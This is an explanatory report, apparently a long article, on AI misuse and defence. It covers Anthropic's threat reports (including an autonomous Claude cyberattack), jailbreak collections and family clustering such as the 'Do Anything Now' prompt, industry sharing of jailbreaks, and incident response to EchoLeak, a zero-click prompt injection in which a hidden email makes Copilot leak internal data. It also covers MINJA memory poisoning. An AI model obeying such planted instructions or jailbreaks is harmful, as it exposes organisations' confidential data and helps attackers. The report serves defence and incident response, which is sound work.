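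That would be a large improvement in six months, so at least part of the rise is probably real. But Anthropic did improve its cyber classifiers after discovering GTG-1002 early in the second half of the study, and the risk score draws on the company's classifiers. The researchers also treat each account as one attacker, so a group with several accounts could count more than once.

The study also states that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but it can't establish this because it measures shares of a selected group of accounts. A monthly count of all the accounts Anthropic banned, along with the number it examined, would be better evidence.

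#### What ATT&CK missed

GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100. It used 30 ATT&CK techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk accounts. Its operators stood out because they had connected the techniques into a system that let Claude carry out one stage after another and choose what to do next.

ATT&CK had no entries for that behaviour. Investigators could use it to record that an attacker stole passwords and then moved to another computer, but not that a model had made the decision and acted on it within seconds. Anthropic is discussing possible additions with MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK. The additions would help investigators at different companies describe such behaviour in the same way.

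Anthropic also used the study to expand its classifiers to catch techniques associated with high risk scores, and its probes to cover other high-risk behaviour. It is developing further signals for attacks in which a model carries out many steps by itself. These are sensible responses, but Guru and colleagues do not report how many more attacks the updated detectors catch or how many more harmless requests they block.

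### Criticism of the reports

When Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, several security specialists complained that its report gave defenders little they could use. The report contained no indicators of compromise, technical traces such as internet addresses or file signatures that other organisations can look for in their own systems. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said it contained no actionable intelligence and described techniques that existing products could detect. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* called it "90% Flex 10% Value".

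Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but asked which tasks AI had accelerated and how often people had to step in. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had agreements with it. This helped those organisations, but smaller companies without agreements did not benefit, and independent researchers could not check Anthropic's account.

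The announcement also greatly overstated the speed of the attack, at first saying that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic publicly corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total at the peak, "often multiple per second". Outsiders had no data with which to catch the mistake.

The 2026 report is better in this respect because it includes indicators for several of the cases. Martin found that security experts had mostly praised it, but he also noted that it gives no overall figures for misuse. Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. They show what some attackers have done with Claude, but not how common such attacks are or how many others the company missed.

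To look at biology more broadly, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had both peaceful and military uses. The broader search was useful because readers could not have learned this proportion from the report's worrying biological case studies alone.

Anthropic also decides which cases to publish, and judges for itself how dangerous they were and whether it disrupted them. Its commercial interests in these reports are mixed. Spies using Claude are bad publicity, but the company benefits from being seen to catch them, and describing what they achieved advertises the model's capabilities. WDBO noted that when Anthropic published the 2026 report, it was planning to sell shares to the public. These conflicts of interest do not make the cases false, but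 they are a reason to give more weight to those that another organisation has confirmed, such as GTG-20006.

### Reports from OpenAI and Google

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts belonging to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a sham research centre that the Russian operators set up for Latin America. Its local staff apparently did not know who controlled it. Much of what it published was their own research, so a search for AI-written text would have missed most of it.

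OpenAI also had an unusual opportunity to check whether the campaigns worked, because the operators had used ChatGPT to write reports on their successes for their superiors. These reports were worth checking because the operators had reason to exaggerate. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that OpenAI investigated the impact of the campaigns they mentioned. False stories placed in established news outlets appeared to reach more people than those spread by fake social media accounts.

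Anthropic rates influence campaigns on a six-point scale of how far their content spread, and found that most of that content drew little or no genuine attention. It has no comparable scale for the damage done in its cyber cases. Martin considers Anthropic's reports more useful to security teams than OpenAI's because they analyse several campaigns in depth and include indicators.

Google published a threat tracker on distillation earlier in 2026, and Anthropic cites it as evidence that other leading developers face the same attacks. Adding up the numbers in the three companies' reports would not give an industry total, because each company covers only the traffic it can see, over a different period and with its own choice of cases.

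David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat disruption team and now works on security at Google, worries that companies may stop publishing such reports. He expects some headlines to blame Anthropic for what people did with Claude without mentioning that the public knows about the misuse only because Anthropic investigated. He works for another AI developer, so he has an interest in gentler coverage, but the problem he describes is real. A company that investigates less will find less misuse, and may look safer than one that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds.

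## Sharing jailbreak intelligence through the Frontier Model Forum

A company can learn from a rival's threat report who attacked and roughly how, but it needs the prompt itself, and quickly, to block a new jailbreak before it reaches its own model. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the association of large AI developers, agreed to share such material privately. How useful this is depends partly on how well each member collects and sorts what it finds.

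### Where companies find new jailbreaks

Developers find new jailbreaks in their own flagged traffic, through red teams and bounty programmes, on public forums and chat groups, and through partner companies. Flagged traffic contains real attacks on the developer's own model, but mostly ones its detectors already recognise. Red teamers focus on what they are paid to test, which may not be what interests a fraudster. Forums show the jailbreaks that people want to publicise. A partner can share an attack before it reaches the developer's model, though it may not work on that model.

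*"Do Anything Now"* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early systematic collection of jailbreak prompts from public sources. Its title comes from a popular prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character without rules. The researchers gathered 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. Over that year, jailbreaks increasingly moved from discussion communities to prompt-sharing websites. The researchers also found 28 accounts whose owners kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days.

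Five of the prompts had an attack success rate of 95% against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. OpenAI could have found it on the same websites, so for eight months the company either missed it or couldn't fix it. But a public collection can't include the jailbreaks that people sell or keep to themselves, and defenders may need those most.

Newer collections fill some of the gaps. For *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) searched real chatbot conversations instead of forum posts, so they found tricks that people used but never advertised. They sorted these into about 5,700 groups. Piet and colleagues' collection, which is organized by date, shows how quickly a detector becomes outdated. All three collections come from the early years of chatbots and contain little about attacks on agents.

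### Sorting prompts into families

Shen and colleagues grouped prompts by their wording. They compared each pair by edit distance, the number of single characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one prompt into the other. A common way to convert this into a similarity score is:

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer prompt)

Two 400-character prompts that are 100 edits apart would score 0.75. The researchers linked every pair whose similarity passed a threshold, then used an algorithm that finds densely linked groups in a network. This produced 131 groups of prompts, which they call "communities".

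Edit distance works well when people copy a popular prompt and change a few lines, but it fails when someone rewrites the prompt from scratch. At the bookshop, it would treat the request for a fictional letter and the same request in Portuguese as different prompts, because they share hardly any text.

Another method converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This would probably group the English and Portuguese letters together. But it might also group prompts by subject, putting a request for a letter that names the murderer beside a prompt in which a customer pretends to be the author and asks for the murderer's name. Those prompts use different tricks, and a defense that blocks one may not block the other.

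The most useful way to sort jailbreaks for repairs is by the trick alone, regardless of what the attacker wants. Jiang and colleagues had a language model pick out the tactics in each conversation before grouping them. Piet and colleagues' test for universal jailbreaks also separates the trick from the original request. The drawback is that a person or model has to decide what the trick is. Many prompts combine several tricks, so one prompt may belong to more than one family.

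### What a useful record contains

A folder of prompts marked "jailbreak" doesn't help another company much. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an exchange with a vague purpose can burden its members with "low-value noise", information that lacks the context recipients need to act on it. If the bookshop wanted to warn other bookshops, a good record might look like this.

| Part of the record | Bookshop's entry | How another shop would use it |
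|---|---|---|
| The trick | Hides the question inside a letter from a character | Checks whether it already blocks this family |
| An example | One working prompt, with a harmless question put in | Writes variants and retrains its detector |
| Test conditions | Date, model version, all safeguards on | Repeats the test fairly |
| Result | 12 successes in 40 attempts | Judges how urgent the problem is |
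| Exposure | Posted on a public forum last Tuesday | Estimates how soon customers will try it |
| Repair | 2 successes in 40 after retraining; more teachers' requests refused | Expects the same side effect |
| Handling | Safety staff only | Limits who can open the record |

The entry on how the jailbreak was fixed may save the recipient the most work, but it is easy to leave out. The test conditions matter because a prompt that jailbreaks a model with its classifiers switched off may fail against the full system.

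A company can send a few prompts instead of a thousand, and even one may be enough, because the recipient can generate variants from it as Peng and colleagues did. The recipient should still treat the record as hostile text, given the contamination that *Rapid Poison* demonstrated.

In the earlier example, a jailbreak succeeded 3,600 times before the repair. If a rival's record of it had arrived just as the attack began, the company would have avoided the 24-hour search and 2,400 of those successes. The record would not have helped if the jailbreak didn't work on the company's model, or if the rival had taken a month to send it.

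### The March 2025 agreement

All the Frontier Model Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed its information-sharing agreement. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement is voluntary, is open only to members and covers three categories of information.

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety or security, including jailbreaks and contaminated training data.
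- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can exchange information about threat actors and technical signs of an attack.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out advanced cyberattacks.

The Forum had spent the previous year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It had also tried out briefings on members' publications, including jailbreaks that Anthropic published and OpenAI's threat reports, and had arranged for researchers at the other firms to be notified. These notices matter because anyone can try a published jailbreak on every company's model the same day.

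The agreement also restricts how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security. For example, members may use the information to improve threat detection, plan incident response, design red-teaming exercises and strengthen safeguards against known attacks. They may also generate artificial training data to close known safety gaps, which would allow the method in *Rapid Response*. A member may not use a rival's warning about a dangerous capability to build a more competitive product, although it would be hard to prove that the warning had not influenced a researcher who read it.

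### What the members have exchanged

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in the covered categories, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could have a harmless or harmful purpose.

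The Forum's mention of repositories suggests that members exchanged whole collections and not just occasional warnings. But it did not say how many jailbreaks the repositories contained, how many were new to the recipients, or how quickly members sent them. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" but did not name any. These statements don't show whether members shared jailbreaks daily or sent only a few files a year.

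The Forum has good reasons to keep the prompts secret, but it could publish figures about the exchange without revealing them. The most informative would be the share of received jailbreaks that worked on the recipient's model and the typical time between discovering a jailbreak and sharing it with other members. Outsiders could then tell whether the exchange helps members respond faster.

The members have also begun to cooperate against illicit distillation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to help them detect it. The report came about six weeks after Anthropic's first public accusations of distillation.

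Companies have particular reason to cooperate against distillation because the same organisation can collect answers from several of their models at once. In the Zhipu case, a warning from Anthropic might have helped the other American company recognise the accounts. No one has published results from this cooperation, and Alibaba's campaign began in May, after the cooperation had started.

### Public and government channels

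MITRE, which maintains the ATT&CK catalogue of attackers' methods, also maintains ATLAS, a similar public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, and includes case studies of real attacks and demonstrations. It gives security teams common names for what they see, which would help with the first line of the bookshop's record, but it describes techniques too generally for a company to train a detector on them.

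In October 2024, MITRE and more than 15 organisations, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, added an incident-sharing scheme. Anyone can submit a report, and MITRE passes anonymised versions to a group of contributors. The scheme is open to organisations that use AI, such as banks and hospitals, as well as to the companies that build it. Organisations that use AI see how attacks affect a finished product, but they usually can't examine or retrain the model inside it.

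The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information sharing and analysis centre for AI, or AI-ISAC. Sectors such as finance and water already have ISACs, which collect warnings from their members and pass them on. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the AI-ISAC, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House cyber office, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

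The proposed AI information-sharing centre was still only a plan in February 2026. Nick Andersen of the US cybersecurity agency CISA said officials and companies were discussing how to avoid duplicating private efforts, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CyberScoop reported that he could give no timeline. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argued for using existing centres. IT-ISAC is one of them, so its preference is unsurprising, but a hospital that receives warnings from its own sector's ISAC may have little use for another subscription.

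The government has moved faster on a clearinghouse for software flaws. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, President Trump directed the Treasury to set one up in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July and said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and prioritise vulnerabilities.

K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes how Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws found by AI tools, removes duplicates and ranks the rest. It sends selected reports to VINCE, an established Carnegie Mellon University platform where researchers and software makers coordinate repairs before they publish a flaw. Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything, and SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration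 had not said which agency would run it from day to day. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

Gold Eagle is therefore operating, but it does a different job from the Forum. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes Gold Eagle's task as finding and validating software vulnerabilities and coordinating the distribution of patches. A jailbreak of a hosted model leaves no patch to distribute, because the provider responds by changing its own service. Gold Eagle might handle an ordinary coding flaw in the software around a model, but its published description does not include exchanging jailbreaks.

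| Channel | What it handles | Who can take part | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities | Six member companies | Operating; exchanges reported in February 2026 |
| MITRE ATLAS | General descriptions of attacks on AI | Anyone can read it | Public |
| MITRE's incident sharing | Anonymised reports of AI incidents | Anyone can submit; contributors receive reports | Opened in October 2024 |
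| AI-ISAC | Threats to AI security | Not settled | Still under discussion in February 2026 |
| Gold Eagle | Software flaws and patches | AI companies, infrastructure operators and government, voluntarily | Operating since July 2026 |

Developers also talk to the government individually. Chris Meserole, who runs the Forum, told a House subcommittee that many have voluntary arrangements with bodies such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). He urged Congress to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. The Forum would benefit from that, but the advice is also reasonable, given that the AI-ISAC had no timeline more than six months after the government proposed it.

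### Antitrust law

The Forum's members are competitors, so antitrust law restricts how they cooperate. Sharing a prompt that gets models to write malware should carry little antitrust risk, since the prompt reveals nothing about prices or product plans. Sharing information about capabilities is riskier, because a company that warns others about a dangerous capability in an unreleased model also reveals what it plans to release.

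Distillation raises the hardest questions about what developers may share. Suppose three developers exchange a list of customers they suspect of copying their models, and all three close the accounts. This would stop a violation of their terms if they were right, but if they were wrong, three of the largest suppliers would have together cut off a smaller competitor, which could look like a boycott. It would be safer to exchange technical signs of distillation and let each company investigate its own customers, but that is slower and gives a suspect time to move. Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. So two months after the reported cooperation began, the companies still didn't know exactly what they could share.

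The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already lets companies share signs of cyber threats, and defences against them, with one another and with the government. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) notes that the Act also shields certain kinds of monitoring and sharing from lawsuits. K&L Gates adds that it can provide antitrust protection and exempt information given to the government from public records requests, but only if a company meets the Act's conditions.

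Congress wrote the Act for attacks on computer systems. It plainly covers a stolen API key, but it covers jailbreaks less clearly. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a poison, it defeats a safeguard but doesn't necessarily compromise any system or data, so a cautious lawyer might not rely on the Act. Congress also specified that the Act does not permit boycotts or the exchange of customer lists, which limits its usefulness against distillation.

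The Act may not last, either. It lapsed in September 2025 and has since survived on short extensions, with further brief gaps. The current extension ends on 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). It is hard for a company to build a permanent exchange around legal protection it may lose every few months. In November, a federal task force discussed standards for how AI developers share cybersecurity information, but it adopted no rule or new protection.

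### Secrets and working attacks

A record of a successful jailbreak reveals something about the safeguard that failed. If Anthropic explained that a certain disguise lowered its probe's score, a competitor or an attacker who obtained the record would learn a little about how the probe works. Companies may therefore prefer to share the prompt but withhold the explanation, although the explanation is often what would help another company find a lasting fix.

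Collections of working jailbreaks are also attractive to thieves. With each copy, more staff can leak the collection and attackers have more servers to break into, and the danger lasts until every recipient has fixed its model. Replacing the harmful question with a harmless one, as in the bookshop's record, helps when a jailbreak works only for a narrow task, but does little for a universal jailbreak because a thief can put a harmful question back.

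The risk that a shared jailbreak will reach attackers is a good argument for sending only a few examples to a few people, and for using a private exchange rather than a public one. The argument is weaker once a jailbreak is on a popular forum, because attackers already have it and secrecy mainly keeps it from smaller defenders.

### Developers outside the Forum

The agreement covers six companies. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum planned a trial with outsiders, starting with other frontier AI companies, and in May it was still working to expand. In the meantime, a start-up that trains its own model has to find jailbreaks itself or wait for someone to publish them. The same is true of the bookshop, which rents its model, even though it may be the first to notice a new jailbreak in its customers' conversations.

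Admitting more companies would make the exchange more useful but harder to trust. Members would be especially reluctant to admit Alibaba or DeepSeek while using the same channel to detect distillation by them. Yet an attacker who fails against Claude can try Qwen or DeepSeek next, and a jailbreak for a capable Chinese model could be just as dangerous. The Forum could partly solve this problem by sharing jailbreak warnings with a wide group of developers and keeping distillation intelligence among the companies that need it.

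Even a wider exchange would help less with open models, which anyone can download. The developer can use a warning to improve the next version but can't retrain the copies people already have. Hosted services that run an open model can add a classifier in front of it, so they would benefit from getting the warnings directly.

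## Incident response guides applied to a data leak flaw in Microsoft Copilot

Most organisations that use AI rent a model they can't retrain, but when an attack gets through, their own staff have to work out what leaked and what to switch off. Two groups published guides to this work in 2025. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public the same year, is a useful test case for these guides because it could have exposed a company's data without any employee clicking on anything.

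### The two guides

OWASP is a non-profit organisation best known for its lists of common software weaknesses. It published its *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) in July. The panel of security specialists who wrote the guide expected to be called in if a generative AI system failed, and had found little public advice on what to do. They wrote it for ordinary security staff without deep knowledge of AI.

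The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS Open, followed in October with its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025). The framework is for a wider audience and specifies which parts security chiefs, engineers, responders, compliance staff and project managers should each read.

Both guides adapt NIST's response cycle. The Coalition assigns AI tasks to the six functions in NIST's current guidance. Under Govern, for example, a company decides who may deploy a new model, and under Identify it lists its models, datasets and prompts. For the response itself, both guides use the four phases of the 2012 edition: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. This is probably the practical choice, since people need to know what to do next during an incident.

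OWASP defines an AI incident broadly enough to include the Air Canada case, in which the airline lost at a tribunal because its chatbot had made up a refund policy. But OWASP's detailed instructions cover only attacks, with one chapter each on attacks against the AI system, its supply chain and an outside model provider. If a company's chatbot makes up a policy with no attacker involved, the company has only the general advice on preparation to follow.

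The Coalition supplies six sample playbooks, which are prepared steps for particular incidents. They cover contaminated training data, prompt injection, false entries in an agent's memory, misleading tags in a search index, hidden triggers in memory or documents, and stolen cloud credentials. The last playbook comes from the 2019 breach of the bank Capital One, which did not involve generative AI.

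The playbooks are written in CACAO, a format meant to let security software run them automatically. Five of the six contain a "decision" step that isn't on the Coalition's own list of CACAO step types, so a team would probably have to rewrite those five before automating them, though people can still use them as checklists.

### EchoLeak

Researchers at the start-up Aim Security spent about three months reverse engineering Copilot and found that an attacker could email an employee a message with hidden instructions for it. When Copilot read the message alongside the employee's other material, it could gather internal information and pass it to the attacker. The attack, called EchoLeak, got past several protections Microsoft had built against attacks of this kind.

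Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* give the main dates:

- **January 2025:** Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft.
- **April:** Microsoft attempted a first fix.
- **May:** Microsoft found further problems and finished the patch.
- **11 June:** Aim published its findings.

Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a repair. One reason was that the flaw was so new that it took time to involve the right Microsoft teams and explain it to them.

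The public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists two severity scores for the flaw, both out of 10. Microsoft rated it 9.3 (critical), and NIST rated it 7.5 (high) in its own database. Both judged that an attack would be easy, would need no help from the victim and could expose a lot of confidential data. Microsoft's score was higher because the company also assumed that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component and that an attacker might be able to alter some data.

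Nobody has reported a victim. Microsoft said that attackers had not exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Three days after publication, CISA also recorded no exploitation.

Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so it could repair the flaw for every customer at once without anyone installing anything. It fixed another Copilot flaw the same way in 2026, according to the Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. But customers couldn't learn from the patch whether someone had already used the flaw, and they would have needed their own records to check for themselves.

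### Records that must already exist

Suppose the bookshop's head office uses an assistant like Copilot, and someone did exploit such a flaw with an email disguised as a publisher's catalogue that got the assistant to leak the shop's supplier contracts. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging most of what the shop would need.

| Record | What the bookshop could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and raw answers | What the employee asked and exactly what the assistant produced |
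| Retrieved documents | Whether the assistant read the catalogue email and the contracts together |
| Tool calls and outgoing connections | Whether anything left the company, and where it went |
| Model and system prompt versions | Which set-up the attack worked against |
| User, time and session identifier | Which entries in separate logs belong to the same event |

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that the assistant receives before any user's request. The shop needs old versions of the prompt because someone may have changed it since the attack.

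Ordinary access logs would show the assistant opening the contracts for an employee who was allowed to read them, which would look like routine use. Only the list of retrieved documents would connect the contracts to the catalogue.

Many companies won't have these records. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, rents out models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's response team warns in *Methodology for incident response on generative AI workloads* that Bedrock does not store prompts and answers unless the customer switches this on. Otherwise, an investigator can see that someone used a model but not what they asked or what it replied. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre also warns that evidence can disappear if an organisation hasn't planned which logs to collect.

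Companies have good reason to store little, because employees type salaries, medical details and customers' names into assistants, and a log containing these is worth stealing. AWS suggests masking sensitive details and limiting who can open the log. Microsoft advises companies to decide before an incident how to balance privacy against the needs of an investigation, because the decision is harder during one.

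The EchoLeak dates suggest that a company may need to keep its records for months. At least 131 days passed between Aim's report and publication. A company that kept 30 days of records could have looked back only as far as 12 May, when Microsoft may already have finished the patch. Even records going back to January might not have covered the whole period, since the flaw could have existed before Aim found it. Few companies will want to store every prompt for half a year, so a reasonable compromise would be to keep the full text for a short time and the lists of retrieved documents and outgoing connections for much longer.

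### Confirming an attack that may not repeat

The bookshop first has to notice that something is wrong. One of OWASP's sample alerts goes off when a single internet address fails more than 50 content checks in ten minutes. That might catch someone trying one jailbreak after another, but EchoLeak needed only one email, and it passed the checks. Another alert goes off when an answer contains text that resembles a password, so it would miss a supplier contract. A better alert for this case would go off when an answer draws on both an outside email and an internal document, and a connection to an unfamiliar address follows.

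OWASP also suggests recognising variations of each malicious prompt by storing its hash, a short code calculated from the text. An ordinary hash changes completely when one letter changes, so it matches only exact copies. To find rewritten versions, the shop would need to measure how similar prompts are, as researchers do when they sort jailbreaks into families.

After an alert, the bookshop can test the assistant by giving it the same email and question again. A second leak of the contracts would confirm the leak, but a clean result would show very little, because the model may answer differently each time and Microsoft may have changed it since. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore tells companies to keep the model's raw output, so that investigators can reconstruct the event without repeating it. The bookshop's strongest evidence would be a single session in which the assistant read the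 email and the contracts and then sent contract text to an outside address.

Both Microsoft and the Coalition for Secure AI recommend using AI to help with investigations, but the Coalition warns that attackers can target the investigator's tools too. A prompt injection in a suspicious email could manipulate the model that summarises it, so the shop should run that model in isolation, with no access to the contracts or the internet.

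The team then has to decide how serious the incident is. OWASP tells the team to score several kinds of impact from 1 to 4 and use the highest score for the whole incident. This suits data leaks because the assistant can work perfectly while exposing the contracts, and an average would understate the severity.

### What to switch off first

OWASP's example targets for a critical incident are to begin containment within 15 minutes, remove the cause within four hours and restore service within eight. The containment target is realistic if the shop has decided in advance who may switch the assistant off. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample division of duties, an engineer takes the model offline, the incident commander is accountable for the decision, and the legal team advises. The shop should get legal advice beforehand, because a lawyer may not be available within 15 minutes.

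The four-hour target is less realistic. The shop could delete a malicious email in that time, but it could not fix Copilot, and Microsoft needed months to fix EchoLeak. A company that relies on someone else's model should plan to work for weeks with some features turned off.

The guides also differ on what to do first. Microsoft wants responders to stop the harm before they investigate, while the Coalition for Secure AI wants them to make forensic copies before containment. The two can mostly be reconciled, because cutting a connection destroys no evidence, while clearing the assistant's memory does. The bookshop could take these steps in order:

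1. Stop the assistant from contacting outside addresses, including through links and images in its answers.
2. Stop it from reading email that comes from outside the company.
3. Disable any tools that send messages or change files.
4. Copy the logs, memory and document index.
5. Delete or reset whatever the attack has contaminated.

If the shop can't control the first three separately, it should turn the assistant off for everyone who received the email, or for the whole office if it doesn't know who did. Responders should also discuss the incident somewhere the assistant can't read. OWASP recommends a backup channel outside the company's systems, such as Signal.

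The Coalition for Secure AI's own prompt injection playbook would be less useful to the bookshop. It has separate branches for instructions that arrive through the user, through retrieved material and through an agent's settings. The branch for retrieved material includes steps for filtering the suspicious document, alerting the security team and recording the incident. It has no step for closing the route by which data leaves or for finding out what has already leaked. A team that followed only this playbook could remove the catalogue email and still be exposed to the next one.

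Both guides also suggest containing an incident by returning to an earlier version of the model, which works well when a recent update caused the problem. This would not have helped with EchoLeak unless the earlier version lacked the flaw, and Copilot's customers could not have done it themselves because they do not run the model. The Coalition for Secure AI also suggests lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are. A lower temperature doesn't make a model better at recognising an attack, and could make a successful attack work more consistently.

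### Cleaning the memory and the index

Deleting the catalogue email from one inbox may not remove all of its content. Other employees may have received it, and the assistant may have stored its text in an index that it searches by meaning. The assistant may also have saved a note about the email in its memory or written a summary that someone filed in a shared folder. It could read the email's instructions again from any of these sources.

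In the Coalition for Secure AI's playbook for a contaminated index, the team first removes the suspicious item from search. A person then reviews it, and the team rebuilds the index from the items that passed. For memory, the team isolates the suspicious entries, compares them with earlier harmless ones, and deletes or relabels the bad ones. If the attack has changed how an agent plans its work, the team resets the agent.

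It's much harder to show that an agent's memory is clean. The Coalition describes a research attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user gets an agent to save false reasoning about, for example, a particular patient. The agent behaves normally until somebody asks about that patient. Standard tests miss the false entry unless they happen to include such a question, so even many correct answers are weak evidence that the memory is clean.

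The bookshop should therefore check where each entry came from as well as how the assistant behaves. The shop can remove everything derived from the catalogue email, then review every entry created after the email arrived. If the assistant doesn't record its sources, it is safest to clear the whole memory and rebuild the index from documents that staff have checked. Employees would lose their saved preferences, but that is a minor loss after a leak of this kind.

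### Testing the fix

A team should test a fix against more than the original attack. Microsoft first tried to fix EchoLeak in April, then found related problems in May. Testers at the bookshop should try rewritten versions of the email, and put the same instructions in a calendar invitation or shared document. They should also check that the assistant can still summarise a genuine catalogue.

As with jailbreaks, a few failed attempts prove little. Testers would need about 300 independent failed attempts in a row to show with the usual 95% confidence that an attack now succeeds less than 1% of the time.

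A customer may not be able to run such tests against a hosted service or find out what the provider changed. OWASP advises asking the supplier for a written statement of what it fixed and what risk remains. A large bank might get one from Microsoft, but a small business will probably have to rely on the public notice.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring service gradually under closer monitoring. The bookshop could restore the assistant for a few employees first and reconnect outside email last. Microsoft's watch period after a repair also helps catch failures that appear only in ordinary use.

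### Microsoft's and AWS's methods

The two companies' own methods have different purposes. Microsoft's is mainly for managing a crisis. It puts one person in command, encourages staff to raise the alarm early, and divides the repair into the three stages described earlier. It also covers the wellbeing of responders, who may spend days reading violent or exploitative material. That concern and Microsoft's new categories of harm would matter little in a leak like EchoLeak, but they would be important if a chatbot had started producing abusive content.

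Under AWS's method, investigators check who had access, then look for changes to the infrastructure, the AI components and the data stores. They also examine what people asked the model, which private data it could reach, and what actions it could take. In AWS's worked example, an intruder finds a company's credentials in a public code repository, removes the model's safeguards and uploads false information to its document store. The company hasn't switched on prompt logging, so its investigators never learn what the intruder asked.

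The first four checks would have found nothing unusual in an attack using EchoLeak, because nobody would have logged in without permission or altered any settings, and the only change to the data would have been one more email in an inbox. The evidence would have been in the last three checks, which depend most on prompt and retrieval logs.

A company could sensibly use Microsoft's method to decide who acts and when, and AWS's to decide what to examine. Both companies sell cloud services and security products. AWS's examples rely heavily on its own tools, so a customer of another provider would have to find the equivalent logs.

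### Do the guides work?

Neither guide includes an evaluation of its advice. The closest evidence comes from Tuscano and Pagna Disso, who used simulated incidents and specialist reviews to test a different framework for generative AI incidents, also based on NIST's guidance. The specialists came from universities, finance and technology companies.

The raters agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, but they could all have applied the framework wrongly. The framework scored 86.4 out of 100 for usability. The most useful result is that teams resolved incidents faster than with baseline procedures, though this was in controlled scenarios. These results don't show whether OWASP's or the Coalition's steps would have limited a real leak.

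The case studies in the guides don't fill the gap. The Coalition for Secure AI lists MINJA among its "real world cases" of memory attacks, but MINJA comes from a research paper. OWASP uses EchoLeak, which has no known victim. The Capital One breach was a real attack, and it shows the risk of relying on frameworks. The bank had formally adopted NIST's cybersecurity framework and had logs of the intrusion, but it learned from an outsider that someone had taken data on more than 106 million people.

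NIST has a similar problem as it considers new guidance. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, slides for NIST's May 2026 workshop, Nelson (2026) asked which example incidents would justify changing the current document. EchoLeak is an obvious candidate as an example of a flaw, but it can't show how well a company responds, because no company is known to have had to respond to it.

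Many organisations may not have a plan to evaluate. Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues write in *When the Playbook Breaks* that very few have a documented response to a successful prompt injection. They work for the consultancy Deloitte, which has an interest in finding such gaps, but OWASP's panel also found little guidance when it began its work.

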